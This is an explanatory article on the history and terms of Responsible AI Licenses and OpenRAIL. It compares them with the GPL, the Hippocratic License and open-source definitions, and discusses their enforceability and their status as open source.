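# Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL and OpenRAIL) and their models in open-source and ethical-source licensing

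## Where did the idea of controlling use through a public license come from?

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) cover AI code, trained models and applications. They let anyone use the licensed work but forbid named uses, such as harassment or disinformation, and they require anyone who passes the work on to impose the same bans. The first such license was proposed in 2018. By then, programmers had been giving software away under public licenses for about three decades, and for much of that time they had argued over whether a license may control what people do with a program. The AI licenses draw on the GNU General Public License (GPL), whose terms apply to every copy of a program, and on ethical source, a movement of developers who write licenses against uses they consider harmful, especially human rights violations. Both came out of that earlier history.

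### How the GPL works

Copyright law gives a program's author the exclusive right to copy, modify and distribute it. Through a license, the author permits others to do these things, usually on certain terms. A public license offers that permission to everyone, without requiring signatures. The Free Software Foundation published GPL version 2 in 1991. Under Section 5, as reproduced in SPDX's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only*, nobody has to accept the license, but "nothing else grants you permission to modify or distribute the Program". Anyone who distributes the program has therefore either accepted the terms or infringed the copyright.

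Permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, set few conditions. The MIT license requires people to keep the copyright notice and license text with each copy, but a company may build MIT code into a closed product. The GPL prevents this with a rule called copyleft. Under section 2(b), any work that someone chooses to "distribute or publish", and that contains or derives from the program, must be licensed as a whole under the GPL at no charge. Section 3 requires the distributor to supply the source code. Section 6 gives each new recipient a license directly from the original author and bars the distributor from imposing "any further restrictions". Under section 4, a distributor who breaks the terms loses the license, but people who received copies from that distributor keep theirs as long as they comply.

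Suppose a firm adds a spell checker to a GPL text editor and sells the result. Its customers can have the source code of the whole editor, including the spell checker, and may give it away. If the firm only uses the improved editor internally, it doesn't have to share it with anyone. Its staff may also write whatever they like with the editor, since under section 0 of version 2, "The act of running the Program is not restricted". Version 3 has the same rule, and Debian's copy of the *GNU General Public License version 3* affirms "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program".

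Some later licenses can impose duties even when nobody hands over a copy of the program. The free-software developer who blogs as mjg59 points to the Affero GPL, under which people who use a program over a network must be able to download its source, and to the Cryptographic Autonomy License, under which they must also be able to retrieve their own data. But these duties are still to give users code or data, and they don't depend on what the service is for.

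### Freedom zero and the Open Source Definition

The GPL deliberately does not restrict what a program is used for. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms. The first, which the foundation considers more basic than the rest, is the freedom to run the program "as you wish, for any purpose". A free license therefore may not even make obeying export-control law a condition of use, unless the requirement is trivial. Copyleft is allowed because it governs distribution and stops people from taking the four freedoms away from others.

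The Open Source Initiative uses ten criteria of its own to decide which licenses to approve as open source. Under criterion 5 of *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (Open Source Initiative, 2006), a license "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". Criterion 6 rules out any license that keeps people from using the program in "a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The annotation presents this criterion mainly as a protection for commercial users.

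Bruce Perens, who drafted the Open Source Definition, recalls a different origin in *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*. The University of California had released SPICE, a circuit simulator, under a license that barred the South African police from using it. When Perens came across the license in the 1990s, apartheid was over and Black officers were serving in the force, but the ban still stood. By his account, it had never had any practical effect either, since the police had no use for a circuit simulator. This failure led him to write rules against discrimination into the guidelines of Debian, a free operating system, and those guidelines later became the definition.

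Moral limits on use are therefore older than the rule that excludes them, and the rule was partly a reaction to one of them. The SPICE case may not count against all such limits, because a ban on a named organization becomes outdated when the organization changes, and a ban on torture would not have become outdated in that way.

### "Good, not Evil"

The best-known early attempt is *The JSON License* (2002), which covers software for JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. It adds the line "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" to the MIT license. The software company Black Duck pointed out that the license defines "Software" but neither "Good" nor "Evil".

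That gap made the clause useless against the people it was presumably meant for. The licensing lawyer Heather Meeker explained in *Good and not Evil* (2019) that it caused little practical trouble because most users could persuade themselves they were not doing evil. Careful distributors, however, had to take it seriously. Meeker quotes the Free Software Foundation, which says that the clause conflicts with freedom zero and that, although it might be unenforceable, "we cannot presume that". A reply on the legal mailing list of Fedora, a Linux distribution, says that software under the JSON license is neither free nor open source and cannot go into Fedora.

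Other drafters tried to be more exact. A developer of Lerna, a tool for JavaScript projects, added a clause barring any organization that had contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and named 16 of them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Johns Hopkins University. The core maintainer, who had approved the change, soon reversed it and described its impact as "almost 100% negative". The Anti-996 License, a protest against working from nine to nine, six days a week, required licensees to obey labor law. Meeker considers it the most professional license of this kind, but notes that its conditions may have nothing to do with the software. For example, an employer who broke overtime rules would lose the right to use a text editor released under the license.

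### The Hippocratic License

*Is Your Open-Source Code Fueling Human Rights Abuses?* (Hunter, 2020) recounts how the writer Shanley Kane drew attention in September 2019 to a $100,000 contract between ICE and Chef, a software automation company. Human rights groups had condemned ICE for separating children from their parents at the Mexican border. Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, deleted Chef Sugar, an open-source library he had written that many of Chef's customers relied on. Chef put a copy back online, as the library's open-source license allowed. The company later promised not to renew the contract, but Meeker credits the public campaign for that and calls the deletion "ultimately toothless".

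Coraline Ada Ehmke, a Ruby developer known for a widely used code of conduct for open-source projects, concluded that authors had too little say over their own work. By her account in LeadDev's *From open source to ethical source* (2020), she released version 1.0 of the Hippocratic License on September 22, 2019. It was the MIT license with an added condition that nobody could use the software for activities that "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" the well-being of "underprivileged individuals or groups". Ehmke later told Hunter that she had meant this version as a "lightning rod" for discussion and had not expected projects to adopt it.

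Within a day, the Open Source Initiative said that the license was not open source and asked Ehmke to change wording that implied it was (message reprinted in Prakash, 2019, *The Great Open Source Divide*). Ehmke replied that the problem was open source itself, because its rules kept developers from protecting their labor from agencies like ICE.

Perens objected at greater length, arguing that ideas of harm differ between people and periods, and that the classical Hippocratic oath itself forbade abortion. He also found the clause self-contradictory, since a war against fascists harms the losers and every successful free program economically harms somebody who sells a rival one. His broadest objection was that a copyright license is a poor substitute for criminal and civil law. He argued that no court was likely to apply this license in a way that changed a violator's conduct, and that Ehmke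 would do better to lobby for new laws, an effort he offered to support. In *The Vaccine License*, a message about a license that made vaccination a condition, Perens (2019) added the democratic argument that good societies act collectively, through courts and governments, rather than letting individuals impose their ethics on others.

Ehmke revised the license in response to the complaint about vagueness. The next wording, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v1.1*, drops "underprivileged" and forbids harm to others "in violation of the United Nations Universal Declaration of Human Rights". Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License* (2019) reported Ehmke's argument that 70 years of cases and scholarship had settled what the Declaration means. The change answers some of Perens's examples, since outcompeting a rival does not violate anyone's human rights. But it also created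 a new problem, because the drafters wrote the Declaration mainly for governments, and most licensees are companies and individuals.

Version 2.0, from early 2020, relied on national law instead. The text in ScanCode LicenseDB bars uses that violate any applicable law protecting human, labor, privacy, environmental "or similar rights". Where the laws of several countries apply, the most protective one governs. In a law firm's advisory, *Rise of Ethical Source Software Licenses*, Kofman (2020) doubted that a multinational company could be sure of complying. A firm that built the code into a product for customers might be in breach because of what one customer did with personal data. Version 2.1 followed in March 2020 and sent disputes to arbitration under the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights, which had launched three months earlier. Ehmke told Hunter that she wanted to keep such cases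 out of court, where corporations have "every advantage".

Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License, released in October 2021, was close to a new license. Sameeul Haque, a lawyer at the nonprofit Corporate Accountability Lab, wrote it, working with Ehmke's Organization for Ethical Source. He explained the reasoning in Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* (2021). Earlier versions referred to outside documents, but this one lists its standards and rewords treaty language so that it can bind private parties. The full text, which appears in NuGet's *Qib 0.0.5-beta License Info*, forbids licensees to hold anyone in forced labor, to torture, to discriminate or to interfere with workers' right to organize, and it requires equal pay for equal work. These duties don't depend on how the software is used, so a company that used a Hippocratic-licensed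 calendar and underpaid women would be in breach even if the calendar had no part in it.

Authors can add optional modules on particular causes. Several exclude licensees for what they are or whom they trade with, including fossil fuel companies, entities that conduct military activities, and anyone who does business in Xinjiang. The law enforcement module covers anyone who sells goods or services to a police agency. Read literally, that includes a bakery that delivers sandwiches to a police station.

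The most unusual addition is a right for victims to sue. Someone suing for negligence must normally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. Under section 4, the licensee accepts this duty toward everyone its supply chain directly affects, and breaches it by violating the listed standards. In theory, workers at a cotton supplier could then sue a clothing retailer whose website runs on a licensed library. Violators lose the license if they don't fix the violation within 30 days of notice, or immediately if a court finds against them. The Organization for Ethical Source acknowledges that no court has yet tested these provisions.

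### Activities, groups and fields

Ehmke's main answer to the Open Source Definition was that her license targets conduct. In a message quoted by Weimer (2020) in *Ethical open source licensing*, she wrote that it discriminates against no person, group or field of endeavor and only forbids using the software to commit human rights violations. For the versions then in force, the argument has some merit, at least on the wording of criteria 5 and 6, since violating human rights is not a line of business in the way that genetic research is. Perens thought that only the criterion on fields ruled the license out. Ehmke's argument fails against freedom zero, because "any purpose" includes bad ones. Replying to her on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Florian Weimer accepted that the rights themselves are reasonably clear, but wrote that people disagree about who can violate them, whether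 anyone can waive them and how to weigh one against another.

That argument no longer held for version 3.0, because one of its modules excludes companies for selling to the police, which plainly discriminates against a group. The Organization for Ethical Source now states that the license fails the two criteria "by design".

Defenders have also appealed to the GPL. *Thoughts on the Hippocratic License* (2022), a post on the blog Third Bit whose author uses the license for personal projects, argues that the GPL also restricts use, but in ways that did not make the hackers of the 1980s uncomfortable. The GPL does attach conditions to a permission for a political end. But those conditions apply to passing software along, and section 0 leaves running it unrestricted, so controlling use needs a separate argument.

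### How many projects adopted it

A fair number of developers sympathized with the idea. Hunter reports a Twitter poll by Tobie Langel, a supporter of ethical source, in which 51 percent of more than 1,200 respondents favored adding a human rights clause to the MIT license. Respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence of what developers at large thought. Ehmke and Langel also ran for the board of the Open Source Initiative in March 2020. Together they won support from 35 percent of voters, but neither gained a seat.

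Use of the Hippocratic License has stayed small. The package index Libraries.io lists 195 packages on its undated page for *Hippocratic License 2.1*. A few are popular, such as VCR, a testing tool for Ruby, and react-leaflet, which puts maps into web applications. Animate.css, a much larger project, began to switch to the license, but its copy on the package registry npm still carried the MIT license. In the GitHub thread *The license on NPM is still listed as MIT*, the project invited a user to keep using that version. When Ecosyste.ms recorded the code repository for version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License in April 2024, it had 30 GitHub stars, a measure of interest, and had not changed since November 2023.

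Mitchell's *Ethical Licenses Talking Points* answers the objection that such a license will harm adoption with "That's the point", since a rule against unethical use ought to keep unethical users away. But it keeps others away too. Kevin Fleming, a technologist at Bloomberg, said that banks with no wish to violate anyone's rights would still refuse the software, because they could not take the legal risk of promising never to do so. Ehmke answered that she did not want her software in a bank that was afraid to make that promise. But a bank's lawyers would advise against signing even if the bank behaved well, and Meeker doubted that any lawyer could responsibly tell a client that it complied.

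## How does a Responsible AI License work, and what did it borrow?

The designers of Responsible AI Licenses came mostly from AI research, and they were dissatisfied with ethics guidelines rather than with open source. By 2020, companies and governments had published dozens of guidelines calling for fair, transparent and accountable AI. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody could enforce these guidelines, which invited "ethics washing", a show of good intentions without a change in conduct. Courts can enforce laws, but legislators take a long time to pass them and often know little about machine learning. Developers who feared misuse could also withhold their work, as OpenAI did when it first released only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2. Other researchers then couldn't check the full model or build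 on it.

Contractor and colleagues proposed writing the guidelines into licenses, which a rights holder can enforce in court. They circulated their paper in November 2020 and published it in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

### Turning guidelines into clauses

One of the paper's examples starts from the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, which says that AI systems must not be developed to spread "untrustworthy information, lies, or propaganda". The matching clause forbids the licensee to use the technology to enable the distribution of such material. Licensees who discover that they are doing so unintentionally must also take countermeasures, "including human agents". The clause therefore adds a continuing duty to intervene but keeps the principle's vague wording. The paper dismisses the JSON license's ban on "Evil" as probably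 unenforceable and tells drafters to use objectively verifiable criteria. "Propaganda" hardly meets that standard, since a government's vaccination campaign is propaganda to people who oppose it.

Another example clause is based on an IBM FactSheet, a form on which developers record a model's training data and where the model performs badly. IBM's weather model learned from data on the northeastern United States and forecasts poorly elsewhere, so relying on it in other regions for storm alerts or navigation could kill people. The clause therefore bars licensees from using the model to forecast weather outside the northeastern United States. Anyone can check whether a licensee has complied, but the ban also covers harmless uses, such as a forecast for a picnic in Ohio.

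The weather clause is also unlike anything in the Hippocratic License. Forecasting Ohio's weather violates nobody's rights, and the clause forbids it only because this model does it badly. A developer could fix this by retraining the model on Ohio data, but the clause would still apply. The RAIL Initiative, the volunteer group behind the licenses, advises people who have fixed such a limitation to ask the licensor for a separate license. Contractor and colleagues offered their clauses as illustrations and did not argue for any of them in particular.

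### The sample license

Contractor and colleagues adapted their sample license from Apache 2.0, a permissive license that grants both copyright and patent rights. On its own, Apache would have let the next developer release a modified version without the use restrictions. The sample license therefore needed a rule that modified versions keep the restrictions, and for this they cite GPL version 2.

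The sample license also lets the licensor disable the software, a power the GPL does not give. According to the paper's discussion of enforcement, a technical cutoff is feasible when the licensor runs a platform or offers the software as a cloud service. A licensor usually cannot disable copies that people run on their own machines.

The paper gets one part of the precedent wrong when it lists, among the terms of the Open Source Definition, that modified versions "must be distributed under the same terms as the original license". The definition only requires a license to *allow* this. If the paper were right, MIT and Apache 2.0 would not be open-source licenses. The mistake makes passing on the original terms look like a feature of all open source, when only copyleft licenses require it.

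### RAIL and the Hippocratic License

The Hippocratic License cannot be the origin of RAIL because it came later. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the RAIL proposal to 2018, and the RAIL Initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* gives the same year for the first licenses. Ehmke released the Hippocratic License in September 2019.

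Ehmke's Hippocratic License could still have influenced later work, since Contractor and colleagues published more than a year after it appeared. But their main text discusses the GPL and JSON licenses and never mentions hers, and they cite a 2016 work by Cooper on robots as the precedent for ethical license terms. The initiative lists open source and Creative Commons, a family of licenses for sharing creative works, as inspirations, and adds only that many other initiatives stand for similar values. The license texts discussed below don't mention the Hippocratic License either. Some drafters may have known of it, but without any document showing that they used it, the Hippocratic License and RAIL are best treated as parallel efforts with a similar aim.

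Later versions of Ehmke's Hippocratic License took their standards from human rights declarations and laws, while the AI licenses took many of theirs from the known weaknesses of models and from draft AI regulation. The AI licenses also restrict only what people do with the licensed work, whereas version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License restricts other conduct too.

### Why BigScience wrote two licenses

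The first RAILs covered source code and finished software. BigScience, a research workshop of about a thousand people led by the AI company Hugging Face, wrote one for a trained model, BLOOM. The model has 176 billion parameters. According to the OECD, it handles 46 languages and came out on July 12, 2022.

BigScience first considered a license that banned commercial use. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, explain that the group found "commercial" hard to define and often irrelevant, because other features of a use were better indicators of its risk. For example, a volunteer can use a language model to harass people without charging anyone, while a company's paid translation service may be harmless. BigScience therefore restricted particular uses. It based the restrictions on the prohibited uses in BLOOM's model card (a document describing what a model can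 and cannot do well), its participants' views, scientific evidence and the European Union's draft AI Act. One restriction, on exploiting the vulnerabilities of a specific group, closely follows the wording of a ban in that draft.

The license from BigScience (2022), dated May 19, applies its restrictions to BLOOM's weights but not to its code. People kept asking whether they could share the model and modified versions of it. The license allowed both, but the name "RAIL" didn't make that clear, as the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* concedes. Meanwhile, Meta had released models such as OPT-175 under terms that also restricted behavior but permitted only research. BigScience and the initiative responded with a new name and a second license, dated August 18, 2022, that anyone could attach to any model.

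Most clauses are almost unchanged, as the initiative says, but the new license narrows the ban on impersonation. The BLOOM license forbade all impersonation, while the new one forbids it only "without their consent", so an actor may now agree to a digital double. BigScience also narrowed a clause that forbade anyone to generate text "in any context" without disclosing that a machine wrote it. When yjernite invited comments in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that this clause would affect the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The August version applies only when someone also places the text somewhere, for example by letting a bot post it.

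The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* sets out how the licenses are named. Each letter after "RAIL" shows what the use restrictions apply to: D for data, A for an application, M for a model and S for source code. A RAIL-MS, for example, restricts the use of both a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets people relicense the work and its derivatives on terms they choose, provided they keep the use restrictions. An OpenRAIL-M therefore lets people use and share a model for free, within those restrictions. A license that allows only research use may be a RAIL, but not an OpenRAIL.

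### OpenRAIL-M clause by clause

Paragraphs 2 and 3 of the license from BigScience (2022) let anyone copy, adapt, sublicense and distribute the model, free of charge, worldwide and forever. They also grant a patent license, which ends if the licensee sues anyone for patent infringement over the model. These grants follow Apache 2.0, and the preamble names permissive open-source licenses as their source.

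Paragraph 4, which governs distribution, shows most clearly how the drafters combined their licensing models. Like Apache, it requires distributors to pass on a copy of the license, mark the files they changed and keep existing copyright notices, and it lets them put their own terms on a modified version. BigScience kept Apache's sentence about those terms almost word for word but inserted "respecting paragraph 4.a." Paragraph 4.a requires the distributor to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that covers the model or a derivative. The RAIL Initiative itself compares this flow-down duty to copyleft.

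OpenRAIL-M resembles the GPL only in part. The GPL applies all its terms to modified programs, while OpenRAIL-M carries over only the use restrictions. A company may fine-tune the model, keep the new weights secret, charge for access and add its own conditions. OpenRAIL-M also lacks the GPL's direct license from the original author and relies on each distributor to include the restrictions in the next agreement. Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked on the licenses at Hugging Face, counts this as an advantage in *Responsible AI Licenses* (2023) because every distributor becomes a licensor who can act against misuse.

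In other respects the license covers more than the GPL. "Distribution" includes offering the model over the internet, which version 2 of the GPL does not cover. "Derivatives" include a new model trained on the original's output to perform similarly, a technique known as distillation. The new model may contain none of the original weights, so it is uncertain whether copyright law would treat it as a derivative.

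Paragraph 5 forbids the uses listed in Attachment A and obliges licensees to "require all of Your users" to comply. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, found this wording loose. "Require" could mean putting a term in a contract, warning violators or even suing them, and Mitchell thought he could argue it either way. Paragraph 4.a obliges distributors to make the restrictions enforceable but does not specify who can enforce them.

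Attachment A has 13 restrictions, and they set different tests:

- Some depend on purpose. A licensee may not generate verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others", which leaves novelists and satirists alone.
- Two also count effects. Discrimination against people with legally protected characteristics is a breach even if nobody intended it.
- The ban on giving medical advice has no such test and applies however good the advice is.

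The last restriction bars generating information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, and gives the example of predicting that somebody will commit a crime. Read literally, it may also stop a refugee's lawyer from using the model to draft an asylum application. The RAIL Initiative tells people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for an exception. The list of restrictions does not mention weapons, though McDuff and colleagues found bans on military uses in some of the other AI licenses they compared.

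Under paragraph 6 the licensor claims no rights in the output, but the user is accountable for it and may not use it in a way the license forbids. Under paragraph 7 the licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, much as in the sample license, and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

### From release to end user

Suppose a university lab releases a language model under OpenRAIL-M. A software firm fine-tunes it into a customer-service chatbot and sells access to a pharmacy chain, whose customers use the chatbot on the chain's website.

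The lab publishes the weights with the license. It doesn't have to monitor anyone afterward, since the RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion.

While the firm experiments in private, it only has to avoid the forbidden uses. It never has to publish its improvements. Selling access counts as distributing a derivative, even if the weights never leave the firm's servers. Its contract with the pharmacies must contain the restrictions, and the firm must notify them that the model is subject to paragraph 5. If it delivers the weights as well, it must include the license, mark the changed files and keep the notices.

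The pharmacies have to bind their own users, most likely through the website's terms of use. They also have to keep the chatbot away from medical questions, because telling a customer whether two drugs mix safely is medical advice. A customer who accepts the terms may not use the chatbot to harass someone, or post its answers on a forum as if a person had written them. A stranger who copies such a post has never used the model or agreed to any terms, so the contractual restrictions don't bind that person.

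If the firm leaves the restrictions out of its contract, it breaks the license, but the pharmacies and their customers may never have agreed to those restrictions.

### Stable Diffusion and BigCode

CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, is dated August 22, four days after BigScience's second license. According to the RAIL Initiative, it has a new preamble and drops two restrictions, on undisclosed machine-generated content and on impersonation. So an illustrator who makes a book cover with Stable Diffusion doesn't have to label it as machine-generated. The dropped impersonation clause had named deepfakes as its example, and image generators are well suited to making them. A fake photograph of a politician breaks the license only if another ban covers it, such as those on defamation, harassment or harmful falsehoods.

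BigCode, a research project on models that write computer code, revised the license more thoroughly in 2023.

| | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | BigCode OpenRAIL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled machine-generated content | Banned in any context | No specific ban | Banned in public contexts |
| Impersonation | Banned without consent | No specific ban | Banned if meant to deceive |
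| Medical advice | Banned | Banned | Banned as a substitute for professional advice |
| Justice, policing, immigration, asylum | Ban on generating information for these | Same | Ban on fully automated decisions |
| Malware | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned |
| Running the latest version | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts | No duty |
| Restrictions to pass on | The same ones | The same ones | The same or similar ones |

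BigCode made the change in the last row to accommodate companies. The OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) reports that the fixed wording could force companies to rewrite existing contracts, and that their lawyers had trouble matching it to the restrictions already in them. BigCode tested clauses against real commercial contracts and then allowed distributors to write "a similar set of restrictions" that achieves the same purpose. If several distributors reword the restrictions in turn, the last user could be bound by a paraphrase of earlier paraphrases, although each distributor must still hand over the original license.

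BigCode dropped the duty to run the latest version because users feared that they would have to pay for every update, even one that made the model worse. It also dropped the licensor's right to update a model or alter its output remotely. It kept the right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a guide to an interim version, says that the models have no built-in mechanism for this. A licensor can only revoke access to a hosted copy.

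A new rule requires anyone who shares the model to pass on its model card, and anyone who shares a modified version to document the changes to at least the same standard. This is closer to the GPL's source-code rule than anything in BigScience's license, because people who build on the model must tell others something about what they built.

BigCode also changed restrictions to depend on intent rather than effect. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants at a higher rate without anyone intending it, the tool's operator breaches BigScience's clause on protected characteristics but not BigCode's, though the separate ban on unlawful uses may still apply. BigCode changed the legal basis of the restrictions as well. It deleted the word "irrevocable" from BigScience's copyright grant, made compliance with Attachment A "a condition to the grants", and added a paragraph stating that the document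 is both a license and a contract.

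## Do these licenses count as open source, and has that limited their use?

BigCode tells users that its license is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, because it restricts what they may do with the model. The other OpenRAILs don't meet the definition for the same reason. It is harder to establish whether this has limited their use, because researchers who count licenses on model-sharing sites can see which license a developer chose but not why.

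### Which requirements OpenRAIL fails

Criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition forbids licenses from restricting use in any field of endeavor. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M bans using the model to give medical advice or to generate information for law enforcement or asylum processes. Medicine is plainly a field of endeavor, even if, as Ehmke could argue, violating human rights is not. OpenRAIL has less trouble with criterion 5, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, because it restricts activities and excludes nobody by name or profession. A police officer, for example, may still use the model for anything the license doesn't ban. Freedom zero is stricter than either criterion because it covers use for any purpose, so even one narrow ban violates it.

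Both standards were made for programs, but in October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which applies the same freedoms to AI systems. Anyone must be able to use, modify and share the system for any purpose, and to use it without asking permission. The developer must also supply the training code, describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and release the parameters under terms that the Open Source Initiative has approved.

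OpenRAIL forbids some uses, so it does not meet the definition's requirement that use be allowed for "any purpose". It also fails the requirement that users not need permission, since the RAIL Initiative advises people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for an exception. The definition accepts terms that require modified versions to carry the original license, so OpenRAIL's flow-down duty is a problem only because it passes on the use restrictions.

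A model released under OpenRAIL fails the definition even if the lab publishes all its data and code. A model whose weights are under the MIT license also fails if the lab discloses nothing about its data. Very few models meet the definition, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). Most models under MIT or Apache 2.0 are therefore open-weight models rather than open-source AI as officially defined.

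Some people wanted the Open Source Initiative to accept these licenses as open source. A panel proposal, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, argued that openness alone does not address the harm from negligent or malicious use. An early draft of the AI definition put ethical and responsible use out of scope and left it to a separate conversation that would include government regulation. The Open Source Initiative's page for *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives "openwashing" as one reason for having a definition. Openwashing is when companies call systems open source although their licenses contain restrictions. This criticism hardly applies to BigCode, which has said outright that its license doesn't qualify as open source.

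Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights under a free and open-source license that allows access, usage, modification and distribution. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk. The article itself doesn't specify whether "usage" means every use. If it does, OpenRAIL's use restrictions disqualify it here too. On a looser reading, OpenRAIL has a fair claim to the exemption, and a research-only license has a much weaker one.

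### The free-software case against use limits

Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, argues against such licenses in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He says first that their conditions would be ineffective. A condition against fraud adds nothing where fraud is already a crime. A condition against torture would fail because the torturer is often a state, and the developer would have to sue in that state's courts, which Stallman expects would dismiss the case on grounds of national security. He also doubts that copyright law allows conditions on use. If it does, he finds that alarming, because publishers could then restrict what readers do with the information in a book.

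Even if the conditions were enforceable, Stallman argues, developers disagree about ethics, so each would add different bans. He imagines one program that nobody may use to process pork, and another that may be used for no vegetable except spinach. An operating system contains hundreds of components, and its users would have to check each one's license before starting a task. He thinks most would give up and turn to proprietary software. Finally, he objects to developers having this power at all. He argues that a pen maker should not control what people write, even though somebody may use the pen to sign an order to torture a dissident.

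The argument about states is strong but applies to only some of OpenRAIL's restrictions. Many of them concern private conduct, such as harassment or passing off machine-written text as human, which may be legal in some countries but which no state has an interest in protecting. The argument about incompatible bans applies directly to AI, because a company may combine a language model, an image generator and a speech model from different developers. McDuff and colleagues accepted in 2024 that a product built from parts under different responsible AI licenses would most likely have to meet the stricter set of restrictions.

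Stallman does allow developers one form of control, the choice of which features to write. This helps less with a language model, because the ability to write a persuasive letter is as useful to a swindler as to a charity. The nearest equivalent is to train a model to fail when someone asks for help in a dangerous domain. McDuff and colleagues (2025) mention that developers may try this if they cannot trace how people use their models.

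Weights are not programs in the usual sense, so it was not obvious that the argument covered them. In a GNU mailing list reply about language models, Stallman (2023) tentatively concluded that the exact classification of weights doesn't matter. He reasoned that they are part of what controls the system's behavior, so developers ought to release them under a free license. In the examples he had heard of, developers either kept the weights secret or restricted freedom zero.

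In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation called RAILs "nonfree and unethical", like any software license that denies users their freedom, according to a summary that wxie (2026) reposted in *RAIL*. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the foundation at length. The foundation objects to the limits on use and also complains that RAILs do not require developers to release the training data, training settings, trained model or source code. It argues that users cannot control their own computing without these, whatever moral restrictions the license contains.

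That second complaint is true, but it applies equally to MIT and Apache 2.0, which don't require anyone to release source code either. It is an argument for copyleft, which the foundation recommends in the same post, and it would still apply if the RAIL Initiative removed every restriction from its licenses. A year earlier, the foundation was still working out its own standard for machine learning. In slides from February 2025, it said that training data should be free, but listed as an open question whether using a system without available training data can be morally justified.

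### A category between open and closed

The drafters of OpenRAIL mostly accept that it is not open source but dispute that it needs to be. Muñoz Ferrandis told Analytics India Magazine that BigScience had found it impossible to release BLOOM under an open-source license because of what people might do with the model. McDuff and colleagues wrote that a small research team that can't afford a lawyer to write a custom agreement must otherwise release its work without restrictions or keep it private. A ready-made license with restrictions gives the team a third option and lets other researchers study the model.

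They also answer the comparison with pens in their 2024 paper. A translation system that often gets words wrong is fine for reading a foreign recipe but dangerous for medical records. Its developers know this, and a legislator writing general rules probably doesn't. But the developers could simply warn users instead of adding license terms. Microsoft does something like this with its Phi models, according to McDuff and colleagues' 2025 paper. It releases the weights under an open-source license and, in accompanying guidance, asks users to think carefully about high-risk applications. Guidance isn't binding, so the case for a license depends on whether anyone would enforce the license.

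PEReN, a French state center of expertise on digital regulation, has sided with the drafters, preferring models that are highly open but whose license "does not allow unethical usage". An essay on the Open Source Initiative's site, *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, went further, suggesting that responsible licensing be treated as a "flavor of open". It acknowledged doubts about enforcement and the growing number of licenses, and cited an argument by John Weitzmann of Wikimedia that use restrictions don't work.

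Creative Commons offers some support for a middle category, since its licenses that forbid commercial use have coexisted for years with freer ones under the same brand. But the word "Open" in OpenRAIL can still cause confusion. According to McDuff and colleagues, it matters to developers who want to emphasize that people can share and modify their work much like open-source code. A buyer who knows only that may not check Attachment A for the use restrictions.

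### Combining RAIL with GPL and Apache code

The difference in category affects anyone who reuses code. GPL version 3 keeps the older version's ban on further restrictions and lets recipients remove any that a distributor adds. The Affero GPL has the same rule. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) explains the rule using the example of software with advertising that nobody is allowed to remove. Developers have tried to get around such rules by writing extra limits into the license file. In 2023, Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses* reported the Free Software Foundation's objection to this practice.

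Suppose a hospital laboratory builds a diagnostic program on a GPL image-processing library and wants to publish the source code under a RAIL that forbids insurers from using the program to set premiums. The GPL covers the combined program and doesn't allow further restrictions such as this ban. The laboratory must drop the ban, replace the library or get separate permission from all of the library's copyright holders. If the library were under Apache 2.0, the laboratory could apply the ban to its own modified version, as long as it kept the required notices. Insurers could still use the original library.

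No one may republish RAIL-licensed code under plain Apache 2.0 or the GPL, because neither license contains the restrictions that the RAIL requires them to pass on.

Most OpenRAIL models avoid the problem because the license covers only the weights. BigCode, for instance, puts its source code under Apache 2.0 and only its models under OpenRAIL. The outcome is less certain when a GPL program loads restricted weights, since it depends on whether the two form a single work. Stallman saw no objection in principle to connecting them. In his 2023 message he recalled that the GNU project has no rule against code in its text editor, Emacs, that interacts with well-known nonfree software. He was describing the project's policy and did not offer a legal opinion about weights.

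### How many models carry a RAIL

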